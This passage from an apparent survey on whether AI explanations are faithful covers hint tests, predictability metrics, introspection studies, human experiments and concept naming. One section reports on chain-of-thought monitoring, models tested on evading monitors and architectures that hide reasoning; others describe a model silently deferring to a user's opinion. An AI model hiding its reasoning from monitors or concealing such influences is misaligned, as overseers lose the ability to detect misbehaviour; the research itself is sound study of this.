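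These edits are interventions on r, but they can't show that the reasoning is complete. In the donut case, the user's opinion may have led the model to write that the act was minor, and that sentence may then have led it to answer "no". The answer would depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning would still omit the influence of the user's opinion.

A researcher could test this by deleting the opinion from the question and the remark that repeats it from the old reasoning, then giving both texts back to the model. If the answer stays "no", the opinion influenced it through the rest of the reasoning. If the answer returns to "yes", the opinion must have influenced it through the deleted parts.

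### Influence that doesn't flip the answer

Planted hints are a special case of a test that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. They inserted a word into a question and, if the answer changed, checked whether the new explanation mentioned that word.

Siegel and colleagues find two faults in this test. It counts an inserted word as relevant only if the top answer changes, so a word that moves an answer's probability from 49 to 51 percent can count as relevant while one that moves it from 1 to 49 percent does not. An explanation that repeats the whole question also passes perfectly, because it never omits anything.

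They replace the yes-or-no check with the total shift in the model's probabilities. If P gives the probability of each answer k before the insertion and Q gives it afterwards, the shift is

I = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

M is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the correlation of I and M over many insertions:

Σ (I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √( Σ (I_i − Ī)² · Σ (M_i − M̄)² )

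It is high only if explanations mention words that matter and leave out words that don't. Take two hypothetical models that give the same answers to a yes-or-no question but explain them differently:

| Inserted word | Probability of "yes" | Answer flips? | Shift | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 0.10 → 0.80 | Yes | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| "local" | 0.01 → 0.49 | No | 0.48 | Yes | No |
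| "old" | 0.49 → 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| "blue" | 0.30 → 0.30 | No | 0 | No | No |
| Correlation | | | | 0.97 | 0.20 |

The yes-or-no test covers only "urgent" and "old". On this test, model B scores perfectly and model A omits one of two causes. The correlation ranks model A higher, because model B's explanations don't mention "local" but do mention "old", which hardly mattered.

Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on three sizes of Llama 2, an older family of open models. In one example, the model had to decide whether a sentence about four horses pulling a carriage implied that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny. On such sentence pairs, the largest model's explanations had a correlation of 0.41 when the model answered first and then explained.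 On a set of common-sense questions the correlation was only 0.08, although the yes-or-no test found fewer omissions there (24 percent against 29). The explanations for those questions tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned the inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

Putting the explanation first didn't reliably help. At all three sizes it lowered the correlation on the sentence pairs and raised it on a third task, spotting the sentence that violates common sense. The metric checks only whether the inserted word appears, so an explanation could mention "joyous", draw an absurd conclusion from it, and score just as well.

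Matton and colleagues (2025) moved from single words to concepts. Researchers change one concept in a question at a time, measure how far the answers shift, and compare this with how often the explanations cite the concept. Suppose the lender's language model gives these results:

| Concept | Shift in the probability of approval | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.6 | 95% |
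| Postcode | 0.3 | 0% |
| Steady job | 0 | 80% |

The explanations omit a real cause, the postcode, and cite a false one, the job. A test with a planted hint could show only whether the explanations omit that hint or falsely cite it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* objects that changing one concept at a time misses causes that work only in combination. In its test of Matton and colleagues' method on breast cancer records, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent. It agrees with Matton and colleagues that explanations are less faithful on ethical questions.

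### Predicting answers to changed questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead tests whether explanations help an observer to predict the model. The observer, another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the answer to the changed one. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

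(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 33 percent. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each changed question differed from the original in at most two features.

For all 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, explanations helped. The scores ran from 11 to 37 percent. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma-3-27B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have scored 91 percent, against 35 percent for one who read the explanations. (*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar comparison with people as well as models making the predictions.)

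Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it goes straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This failure differs from the donut case, where the reasoning left out the user's opinion as a cause but the points it did make may have had some influence. GPT-5.2's explanation implied something false, that the car would also go straight on after the swap. Adding a sentence about the opinion would repair the donut explanation, but GPT-5.2's needs a different principle. Neither failure shows an attempt to deceive. A failed hint test by itself shows only that an explanation left something out. To show that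 a stated reason is false, someone has to change the thing it refers to, or hold it fixed and change something else, and find that the answer doesn't match what the reason implies. Because models choose their words partly at random, this takes repeated answers rather than a single pair.

The choice of changed questions also limits what the positive results show. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* draws these questions from real records to keep them realistic, but the false steady-job explanation would get a perfect score on the lender's old records. Features in real medical records are less strongly correlated than in the lender's, but many are still correlated.

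In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an automated procedure that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, forms hypotheses about the cause, and tests each one by changing the prompt and sampling new responses. For example, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a short program with a function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in 1 of 30. The names evidently caused the mistake, which a reader could easily miss in the original response.

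Karvonen and colleagues also gave an observer model tools that read activations, including the verbalizers described earlier. The observer predicted the effects of such edits no better than an observer that read only the conversation.

### Rewarding explanations that predict

If explanations are judged by how well they help predict a model's answers, developers can also train models for this. Hase and Potts reward a model for reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. When the original reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the hint's influence, and the rewritten version becomes a training example.

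On multiple-choice questions with hints, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's monitoring score by about 35 points. On sentence pairs, the monitor caught 87 percent of influenced answers, up from 12 percent, with fewer than 3 percent false alarms. In the donut example, the trained model still defers to the user, but its reasoning now shows this. It first calls the act inconsiderate and leans towards "yes", then states that it will adjust to the user's opinion, and ends with "no". Only instructing a model to reason faithfully achieved much less.

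The improvement was mostly limited to hints in favour of an answer, for which another model's score rose from 34 to 72 percent. For hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57 percent. For other kinds of changes, such as asking for the least instead of the most, predictions improved by about 2 points. Training on hints didn't improve predictions for these other changes, nor did training on those changes help with hints.

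A more basic difficulty is that a model can become more predictable without becoming better at explaining itself. Hase and Potts found that, on two of the four datasets, predictions of these other changes improved because the answers themselves became more consistent. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which also uses predictability as a training signal, gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An explanation of that rule would be accurate and easy to apply, but the rule is a poor one.

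Training a model to explain its answers can change how it answers, so its explanations may describe its behaviour before the training instead of its current behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for this by training a model on correct statements about how removing part of the input would change its original answers. It then compares the trained model's predictions with both its original and its current behaviour.

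Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on a simpler task, answering yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. This worked on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, neither of which had appeared in training. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same conversations, although Opus is much stronger than the smaller of them. Training models to write out explanations was less successful. On new investigations, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific what-if claims that were often wrong. The training therefore does much more for someone who can put a hypothesis to the model as a yes-or-no question than for an applicant who asks an open "why" and needs the model to come up with the right hypothesis.

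### Whether models can observe themselves

A model might explain its answers well because it can inspect the process that produced them, or because it has learned what models like it usually do. To distinguish between these possibilities, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The explainers that Li and colleagues trained had a similar advantage when they explained their own model.

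Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The studies use different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The explanations a model gives without being trained to explain itself may also reflect habits that shape its answers, even if the model doesn't inspect the particular answer.

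*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states rather than from the ordinary computation. The paper then re-examines experiments that seemed to show introspection.

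In one kind of test, Ji-An and colleagues sorted short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, into two groups according to a model's activations. The model saw some examples and predicted the group for new descriptions. It may not have needed access to its activations for some of the groupings, because a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing the input words did as well or better. For groupings based on ethical violations, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the groups no longer matched anything in the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

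The other kind of experiment meets the first condition by design. Lindsey (2025) added a vector representing a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The models sometimes reported the interference. Singh and colleagues added a third situation, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without any change to its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also often reported interference with their activations in this third situation. When the researchers offered prompt manipulation as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may have been sensitive only to something unusual.

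Even if a model reliably detected changes to its activations, that wouldn't show that it introspects. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be right every time without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. They conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

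A model can explain its answers correctly without introspection, because it may have learned what its habits are and can describe them as an outside observer could. Introspection would matter most for causes that leave no trace in the question or the answer, such as the model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested.

### Reasoning as a source of warnings

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task. Monitorability is the extent to which this works. It does not require full faithfulness, since reasoning that misstates half of the causes of an answer can still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper it summarises, Guan, Wang and colleagues warn that changes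 in training or continued scaling could weaken monitorability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as reporting that a later version is even better at evading monitoring in some tests.

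These results concern what a model can leave out when told to, so they don't measure how often its ordinary explanations omit causes. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers attribute the decline in transparency from GPT-5 to Astra partly to greater ability, which lets models solve hard problems in fewer written steps, and partly to architecture, training methods and the cost of long reasoning. In some of their tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

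Model architecture could become the larger concern. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) covers Astra's use of looped Transformers, networks that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without writing out the steps. The safety experts it cites worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people can't see the reasoning steps at all. In the causal graph, more of the question's influence on the answer would then be direct, bypassing the written reasoning that people can read.

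## Studies of what people learn from machine explanations

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still leave its reader with a false belief about what caused the decision. This depends on how the reader interprets the explanation, which researchers can't learn by comparing the text with the model. They have therefore also studied people as they read explanations, asking them to predict the model's decisions, state the rule it follows or work with it.

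### The intentions readers supply

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, borrow a distinction from social science. Causal attribution identifies the chain of steps that led to a decision. Social attribution also assigns an intention to those steps, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People readily attribute intentions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Similarly, someone who notices that a translation program always makes doctors male may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

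The main example is a kind of text classifier with two components. The selector highlights some words, and the predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

Suppose a reviewer praises a movie about the history of Iran and is disappointed only that it is so short. In the training data, "Iran" was associated with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed" was. The selector has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It may therefore choose a negative label because of "Iran" but highlight only "disappointed", from which the predictor outputs the same label. A reader will think the system made an innocent mistake about the word "disappointed", even though changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the label positive.

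Nothing in the training guarantees that the selector summarises the text before any label is decided, though the reader has assumed this. When Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the decisions from the position of the highlights, without the words, it did better than chance (for one system, 62.8 percent on a film review task where chance is 50). The selector could therefore be passing on its own decision through the pattern of highlights, though the result doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

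Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The model first labels the whole text, then a selector looks for words that produce the same label by themselves, and a final step verifies that they do. Readers can then safely take the highlights as evidence that supports the decision. This corrects the reader's idea of what a highlight is, but the highlights can still omit a cause of the decision. For example, "disappointed" could pass the check even if "Iran" had determined the label.

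Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) apply the same concern to other methods in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They judge an explanation both by the information it contains and by what the reader understands from it.

### Asking people to predict the model

The main experimental design measures understanding by prediction:

1. One group of people studies a model's decisions with explanations, and another group studies the same decisions without them.
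2. Everyone predicts the model's output for new cases, or for edited versions of cases they have seen.
3. The difference in accuracy between the groups estimates what the explanations taught.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes this comparison with language models as the readers. Edited cases are the better test of causal content, because a false rule like the steady-job explanation can fit every case on record.

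Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested people on new cases. They showed 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, among random ups and downs of similar size. A coloured band marked the part of the curve that had decided the class, but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. Participants had 20 practice rounds, learning the right answer after each guess, then 20 test rounds without feedback.

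The researchers sorted the curves themselves instead of using a real model, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and could make it worse by shifting the band sideways.

| Overlap of the band with the real peak or valley | Correct predictions | People who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

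Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The drop in accuracy between 100 and 85 percent overlap was too small to be distinguished from chance variation, but below 85 percent most of the benefit was gone. Even the perfect explanation helped only some people. Of the 51 who were given it, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the test rounds correctly, and many of the others did little better than guessing.

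Of those 23 successful people, 12 named the real rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The last eleven may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, or they may have learned some cue that usually went with the peaks and valleys. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the test curves came from the same source as the practice curves. Edited curves could have done so, for example with a peak turned upside down and everything else left the same.

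Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment compares better explanations with worse ones and can't show how people would have done without any. People may have scored near chance at 70 percent overlap because the band was useless, or because it drew their attention away from the right place. They also couldn't use their knowledge of the world, which makes the task a clean test of the explanation but unlike deciding on a loan or making a diagnosis.

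Asking people whether they understand is no substitute for testing whether they do. Of the participants given perfect explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40 percent at 70 percent overlap and 37 percent at 55 percent overlap. Across the study, people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy at 0.24 or less. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found something similar with explanations based on SHAP. In its studies of 40 and 107 people, participants' sense of understanding shrank once the researchers examined it.

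*CausalXRL* (2026) explains game-playing agents with causal graphs. Participants rated the graphs favourably, although the graph of an agent's overall behaviour did not show the strength or direction of each cause's effect. One participant accepted this omission because average effects can mislead, but thought users might still want an overall impression of direction. Ratings like these measure whether people like the graphs, but not whether they could use them to predict an agent's behaviour.

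### Contributions read as advice

People who read an attribution often want to know what to change. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants usually understood which features ranked highest, because the explanation displayed this directly. But four of them also thought the sign and size of a feature's contribution showed which way to change the feature. If a feature counted against the applicant, they concluded that increasing or decreasing it would help.

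A small example shows why this fails. Suppose a lender likes applicants to have about four credit accounts and adds −|n − 4| to the score for an applicant with n accounts. If the numbers from 1 to 7 are equally common, the average of this term is −12/7. An applicant with one account and an applicant with seven both get −3, so for both the contribution of this feature is

−3 − (−12/7) = −9/7 ≈ −1.3

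The explanations are identical and correct, yet the first applicant should open an account and the second should close one.

Participants made different mistakes with other formats. Four participants who were given a list of the smallest changes needed for a different result assumed that any feature that had to go up must have counted against the applicant. All the participants tried to rank the features using curves that showed how the prediction varied with each feature for one applicant, and some expected the same curves to hold for other applicants. The explanations contained no false statements, but participants filled the gaps with their own assumptions. Many of the mistakes concerned the what-if claims that make up causal content.

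Experts do this too. Sarpong and Commey list claims from published papers, including that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. For the applicant with one account, the attribution is −1.3, but one more account would raise the score by 1. Another claim draws a conclusion about the world from the model, treating a feature's higher attribution as proof that it matters more for the underlying phenomenon.

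MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a study of eleven AI professionals at Microsoft who used two popular interpretability tools on a model trained on census data. They tended to misread the charts and trust them too much, even when the researchers had manipulated the output to make no sense. Harmanpreet Kaur, one of the researchers, was surprised to see people make up stories to justify oddities in the data.

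*Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) tested whether what-if explanations change people's beliefs about causes in the world. It compared people who saw an AI's prediction with a what-if explanation, people who saw only the prediction, and people who were told nothing about an AI. Participants also judged how well each feature predicted the outcome, so that a stronger belief in causes could be distinguished from a stronger belief in correlations. The what-if explanations made people more inclined to see the features as real causes. Reminding people that AI systems capture correlations, which needn't be causal, weakened the effect.

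A warning of this kind is easy to give, but it has limits. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) also argues that stating an explanation's scope helps to prevent overgeneralisation. It adds that nobody can list everything an explanation leaves open, and that a list works only if readers understand it and know how to apply it.

False beliefs can also outlast the explanation. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, an AI gave some participants correct advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up flawed ways of reasoning that an evaluation of the advice alone would have missed, and this impaired their work once they no longer had the AI's help.

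### What the reader has to know already

Studies of whether explanations improve people's decisions have had mixed results. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that they mix up three things a person might come to understand. In the case of a lender, these are:

- The task's boundary, which separates applicants who would repay from those who wouldn't.
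- The model's boundary, which separates applicants the model approves from those it refuses.
- The model's error, meaning the applicants for whom the first two disagree.

Chen and colleagues prove two results with causal diagrams. If people can't see the model's output for a case, an explanation can help them work it out. But once they have seen the output, an explanation computed from the model alone can't improve their judgement of the right answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The explanation comes from the model, so it contains no further information about who really repays. (The proof assumes that the output is already the best answer the model can give.)

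They illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport. But unlike a person, the alien doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether the association is right.

The reader's knowledge may concern relevance (whether a feature should count at all) or mechanism (in which direction it should count). For example, a knowledgeable reader who sees that a forecast of reoffending relied on race can tell that the forecast may be wrong. Explanations can also extend what people know. In a collection of real and fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a sign of a fake. The writers of the fakes had been told to review Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay rarely mention a particular street or neighbourhood. But highlighting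 the word doesn't give this reason, so readers have to think of it themselves. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) warns that, without help, they may think of a wrong one.

Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, given the person's age and education. Participants also saw an AI's prediction and which of the two features had supposedly mattered more. For 106 of them, the researchers replaced the names of the features with "A" and "B". This group agreed with the AI 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.3 percent for the group that saw the real names. Some of the difference is unsurprising. Half of the predictions, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree, contradicted what most people would expect, and only people who saw the real names could object on those grounds.

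A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation, using 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. For the same kinds of profiles and the same predictions, they agreed with the prediction 90.7 percent of the time when the explanation cited education and 83.6 percent when it cited age. The stated reason therefore had a small effect on whether people accepted the prediction. The profiles and predictions were artificial, so we can't tell from agreement whether the explanations helped anyone catch a real error.

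People's existing beliefs can worsen their decisions as well as improve them. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service, where counsellors used a model's forecasts of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw SHAP values, and they made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature about which they held a conflicting belief. Wan and colleagues suggest that the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from others that mattered, which they call causal overattribution. The counsellors had the knowledge that Chen and colleagues require, but the SHAP values gave them no way to tell whether their belief or the model's use of the feature was better justified.

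### Agents that play games

Games make it easier to give people a real causal account of an agent's behavior, because researchers can change one thing in the game and watch what the agent does. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, first tried this on an agent that had learned Amidar, an old video game about covering a board while dodging enemies. The agent seemed clever because it would approach an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment. The researchers hoped to produce explanations like "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have kept going if the enemy hadn't been there".

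They couldn't, because the agent reacted inconsistently to the altered situations. Its score collapsed when they removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited or moved the player. The agent had apparently memorised good moves for familiar situations. Druce and colleagues call its actions fundamentally unexplainable and compare it to an actor who leaves the room because the script requires it. "Unexplainable" may be too strong, since the arrangement of pixels still caused the moves. But the agent didn't have the intention that onlookers saw in its play, and no statement about enemies and side streets would have predicted what it did next.

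The researchers switched to the strategy game StarCraft 2 for a user study. Players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand control of one group to an AI. The researchers had deliberately given the AI flaws that made it fail in about a third of the attacks. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of marines was odd, the AI would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. A separate causal model linked conditions that a player could recognise, such as the position of the enemies, to the AI's actions. Players used this model to examine recorded games.

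After seeing these explanations, players understood the AI better and scored higher. They chose more wisely when to use it, and some placed their own units to lure enemies out of the bottom left. This luring is good evidence that causal content reached the players, because they had turned a what-if claim into an intervention of their own. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. How much the causal model contributed by itself is less clear, since players also had a guided tutorial, read explanations aloud and compared striking examples of good and bad play. The researchers had also planted the flaws as simple rules, so the causal model had something definite to find, unlike in Amidar.

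Many players started with wrong ideas and held on to them. Some understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail that way. Others said the AI was scared of big enemies, or described elaborate tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. All of them had experience with commercial games, whose designers make computer opponents behave as players expect.

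Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl built a system that caters to such expectations. They recorded people talking aloud while playing Frogger, a game about crossing a busy road, then adapted a translation network to turn game actions into similar sentences. MIT Technology Review reports that whenever a separate network playing Frogger moved, the translation network produced a reason, such as "I'm moving left to stay behind the blue truck".

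The sentence is easy to follow and reads as a causal claim, implying that the frog would have moved differently without the truck. But the translator learned from recordings of what people say about such moves, which contain nothing about how the playing network chooses them. If the network had memorised its moves like the Amidar agent, the translator could still produce the same sentence. To check the reason, someone would have to remove the truck and see whether the frog still moves left. Ehsan's aim is partly different, since he wants explanations to provoke reflection as well as agreement. Riedl recalls that commentators on a match by the Go program AlphaGo talked about what it was "thinking". The program didn't work that way, but he found the commentary essential for following the game. Such commentary may be enough for a spectator, but someone deciding whether to rely on the program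 needs the reason to be true.

### A few causes out of many

An explanation can't give the reader all of a causal model, even an accurate one. Druce and colleagues found that there were almost always many changes, or combinations of changes, that would have altered an agent's action, and that it was far from clear how to rank them. People choose among causes all the time. If flowers die because nobody watered them, we blame the gardener and not the Queen of England, although either could have saved them by watering them. We expect gardeners to water flowers, so the gardener's failure is abnormal.

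*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found a similar preference in an experiment on AI. Fifty people judged a case in which a user gave an AI a harmless goal and the AI chose harmful means that lost money. They rated the AI as much more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2). The AI's breach of a norm is one possible reason, but the AI also acted closer in time to the loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of abnormality.

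People do care whether a statement explains what happened. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants watched an agent move around a map and ranked three statements about its beliefs. Their rankings correlated at 0.81 with a measure of how far each belief accounted for the agent's actions, but at only 0.36 with the statement's accuracy and 0.43 with its informativeness. This is encouraging for causal explanations, but it may also partly explain why the Frogger sentences appeal to people, since they give a reason for each move whether or not it is the real one.

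People also explain by contrast. Jacovi and Goldberg, drawing on a 2019 survey by Tim Miller, note that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened rather than something else, and often leave the alternative unstated. "He drank the water because he was thirsty" is a fine answer if the alternative was drinking nothing, but not if it was drinking tea.

Suppose a lender grants a full loan to applicants with an income of at least 5 and no past default, a half loan to those with an income from 3 up to 5 and no default, and nothing to anyone else. An applicant with an income of 4 and one default gets nothing. If the question is why they didn't get a half loan, "because of the default" is a complete answer, since they would have got one without it. If the question is why they didn't get the full loan, the same answer is incomplete, because their income would also have to rise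 to at least 5.

When defaults are rare, the default is the abnormal fact, and most people would probably name it first for either question. So selecting a cause doesn't by itself destroy causal content. Stating the contrast makes a short answer more exact, because the reader learns which change would have led to which result. Causal content is lost when the explainer and the reader have different alternatives in mind, and a list of feature scores doesn't help either of them notice the mismatch.

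## Concepts that lack a word on the other side

A refusal letter that cites a default is easy to follow because the lender's model has a field for defaults and the applicant knows what a default is. But a neural network may base a decision on something people have no word for, and a human word may match no single state of the network. Leaving concepts out of the explanation isn't a good alternative, because a saliency map that highlights a red sports car doesn't show whether the model relied on "red", "car" or "sporty", or how it would treat a red van.

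### When a name fits

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats this as a question about names. Imagine a person who has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the machine's variables. Turning a knob is an intervention on the thing described, so the colour knob repaints the object in a picture. If a knob moves a variable in a way that the person can follow, they can give the variable the knob's name. In the simplest version, where the human concepts don't affect one another, the machine's variables are aligned with them if each has the form

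M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here M_j is the variable, G_π(j) is the one human concept assigned to it, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns the concept's value into the variable's value. Alignment has two conditions:

- While the assigned concept stays fixed, the variable doesn't change, even if somebody forces other concepts to new values.
- On average, the variable either always rises or always falls as the concept's value rises.

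Without the condition on rising and falling, a variable could depend on temperature alone but in a scrambled order. If its values were 5, 1 and 9 at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, nobody could guess its value at 25 degrees. Alignment also depends on the reader, since a doctor can use the name "intraepithelial" but most patients can't.

Suppose a network receives pictures of circles and squares, each either blue or red, and engineers have named one of its variables "colour". The variable's value is c + 0.2s, where c is 0 for blue and 1 for red, and s is 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. Blue objects get 0 or 0.2, and red ones get 1 or 1.2. A check against the true colours finds no errors, because every blue object has a value below 0.5 and every red one has a value above it. But the variable isn't aligned with colour, since it also changes with shape.

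Suppose the rest of the network accepts squares and rejects circles, and its output depends on the shape information in this same variable. An engineer takes a blue square, which the network accepts, and sets "colour" to 1 to make it red. The network now rejects it. The engineer will probably conclude that the network rejects red objects, but the edit also changed the shape, because 1 is the value for a red circle. To change only the colour, the engineer would have had to set the variable to 1.2.

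Researchers call this concept leakage. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* measures it by how much the named variables help to predict something they shouldn't reveal:

Λ = max_q E[log q(y | m)] − max_r E[log r(y)]

The values of the named variables are m, and y is what they shouldn't reveal, which in the example is the shape. The predictor q uses m to predict y, while r predicts y without it. If circles and squares are equally common, r can only give each a probability of 1/2, so its average logarithm is −0.69. With the "colour" variable, q always gives the correct shape a probability of 1, so its average is 0. The leakage is therefore 0.69, the most it can be for two equally common shapes.

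Careful labelling doesn't prevent leakage. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to recognise the shape and size of small white figures, with correct labels for both and every figure at the centre of the picture. When the figures later appeared near the edges, a classifier that saw only the "shape" and "size" variables could predict better than chance which of two opposite corners a figure was closer to.

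The paper proves that aligned variables have no leakage. It also argues that variables with zero leakage contain no stray information, which seems to be a mistake. If the "size" variable also carried a figure's vertical position, but y depended only on whether the figure was on the left or the right, the leakage Λ would be 0 as long as the vertical and horizontal positions were unrelated. An auditor would have to repeat the test for everything a variable might carry.

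Translation is harder when human concepts affect one another. Heating a piece of metal, for example, changes its colour. A network might have one variable perfectly aligned with the metal's temperature and another perfectly aligned with its colour. If somebody heats the metal, both variables change, as they should. But if somebody overwrites the temperature variable, the colour variable may stay the same, because nothing in the network connects the two. Both variables are named correctly for what they track in the metal, but anyone who used them to work out what heating does would get the wrong answer.

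A well-named concept can also be irrelevant to the decision, just as a probe can detect a concept that the model never uses. Finding a good match can require many labelled examples. Matching 20 yes-or-no concepts to a model's variables might take up to 2^20 (about a million) examples if the variables mix the concepts together, but only around 20 if the variables are already aligned with the concepts.

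### Training a new word

Alignment assumes that people already have a suitable concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts, and people still don't know what general idea lay behind it. Even where both sides seem to share a concept, such as positive sentiment, the machine's version probably differs from ours, and the familiar name hides the difference. They therefore want new words. They argue that long descriptions in existing words are awkward to use and hard to combine with others, just as it would be awkward to talk about houses without the word "house".

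They also propose a way to create such words. A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for every word it reads, the word's embedding. Adding a word takes three steps:

1. Give the new word w an embedding of its own, which may start as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Write requests that contain w, such as "Give me a w answer", and pair each with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
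3. Adjust the embedding of w, and nothing else in the model, until the model prefers the answers that show the concept.

In symbols, training looks for

min over E_w of E[ L(x, y_c, y_r) ]

where E_w is the embedding, x is the request, y_c and y_r are the chosen and the rejected answer, and L is small when the model prefers y_c. Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever w is absent.

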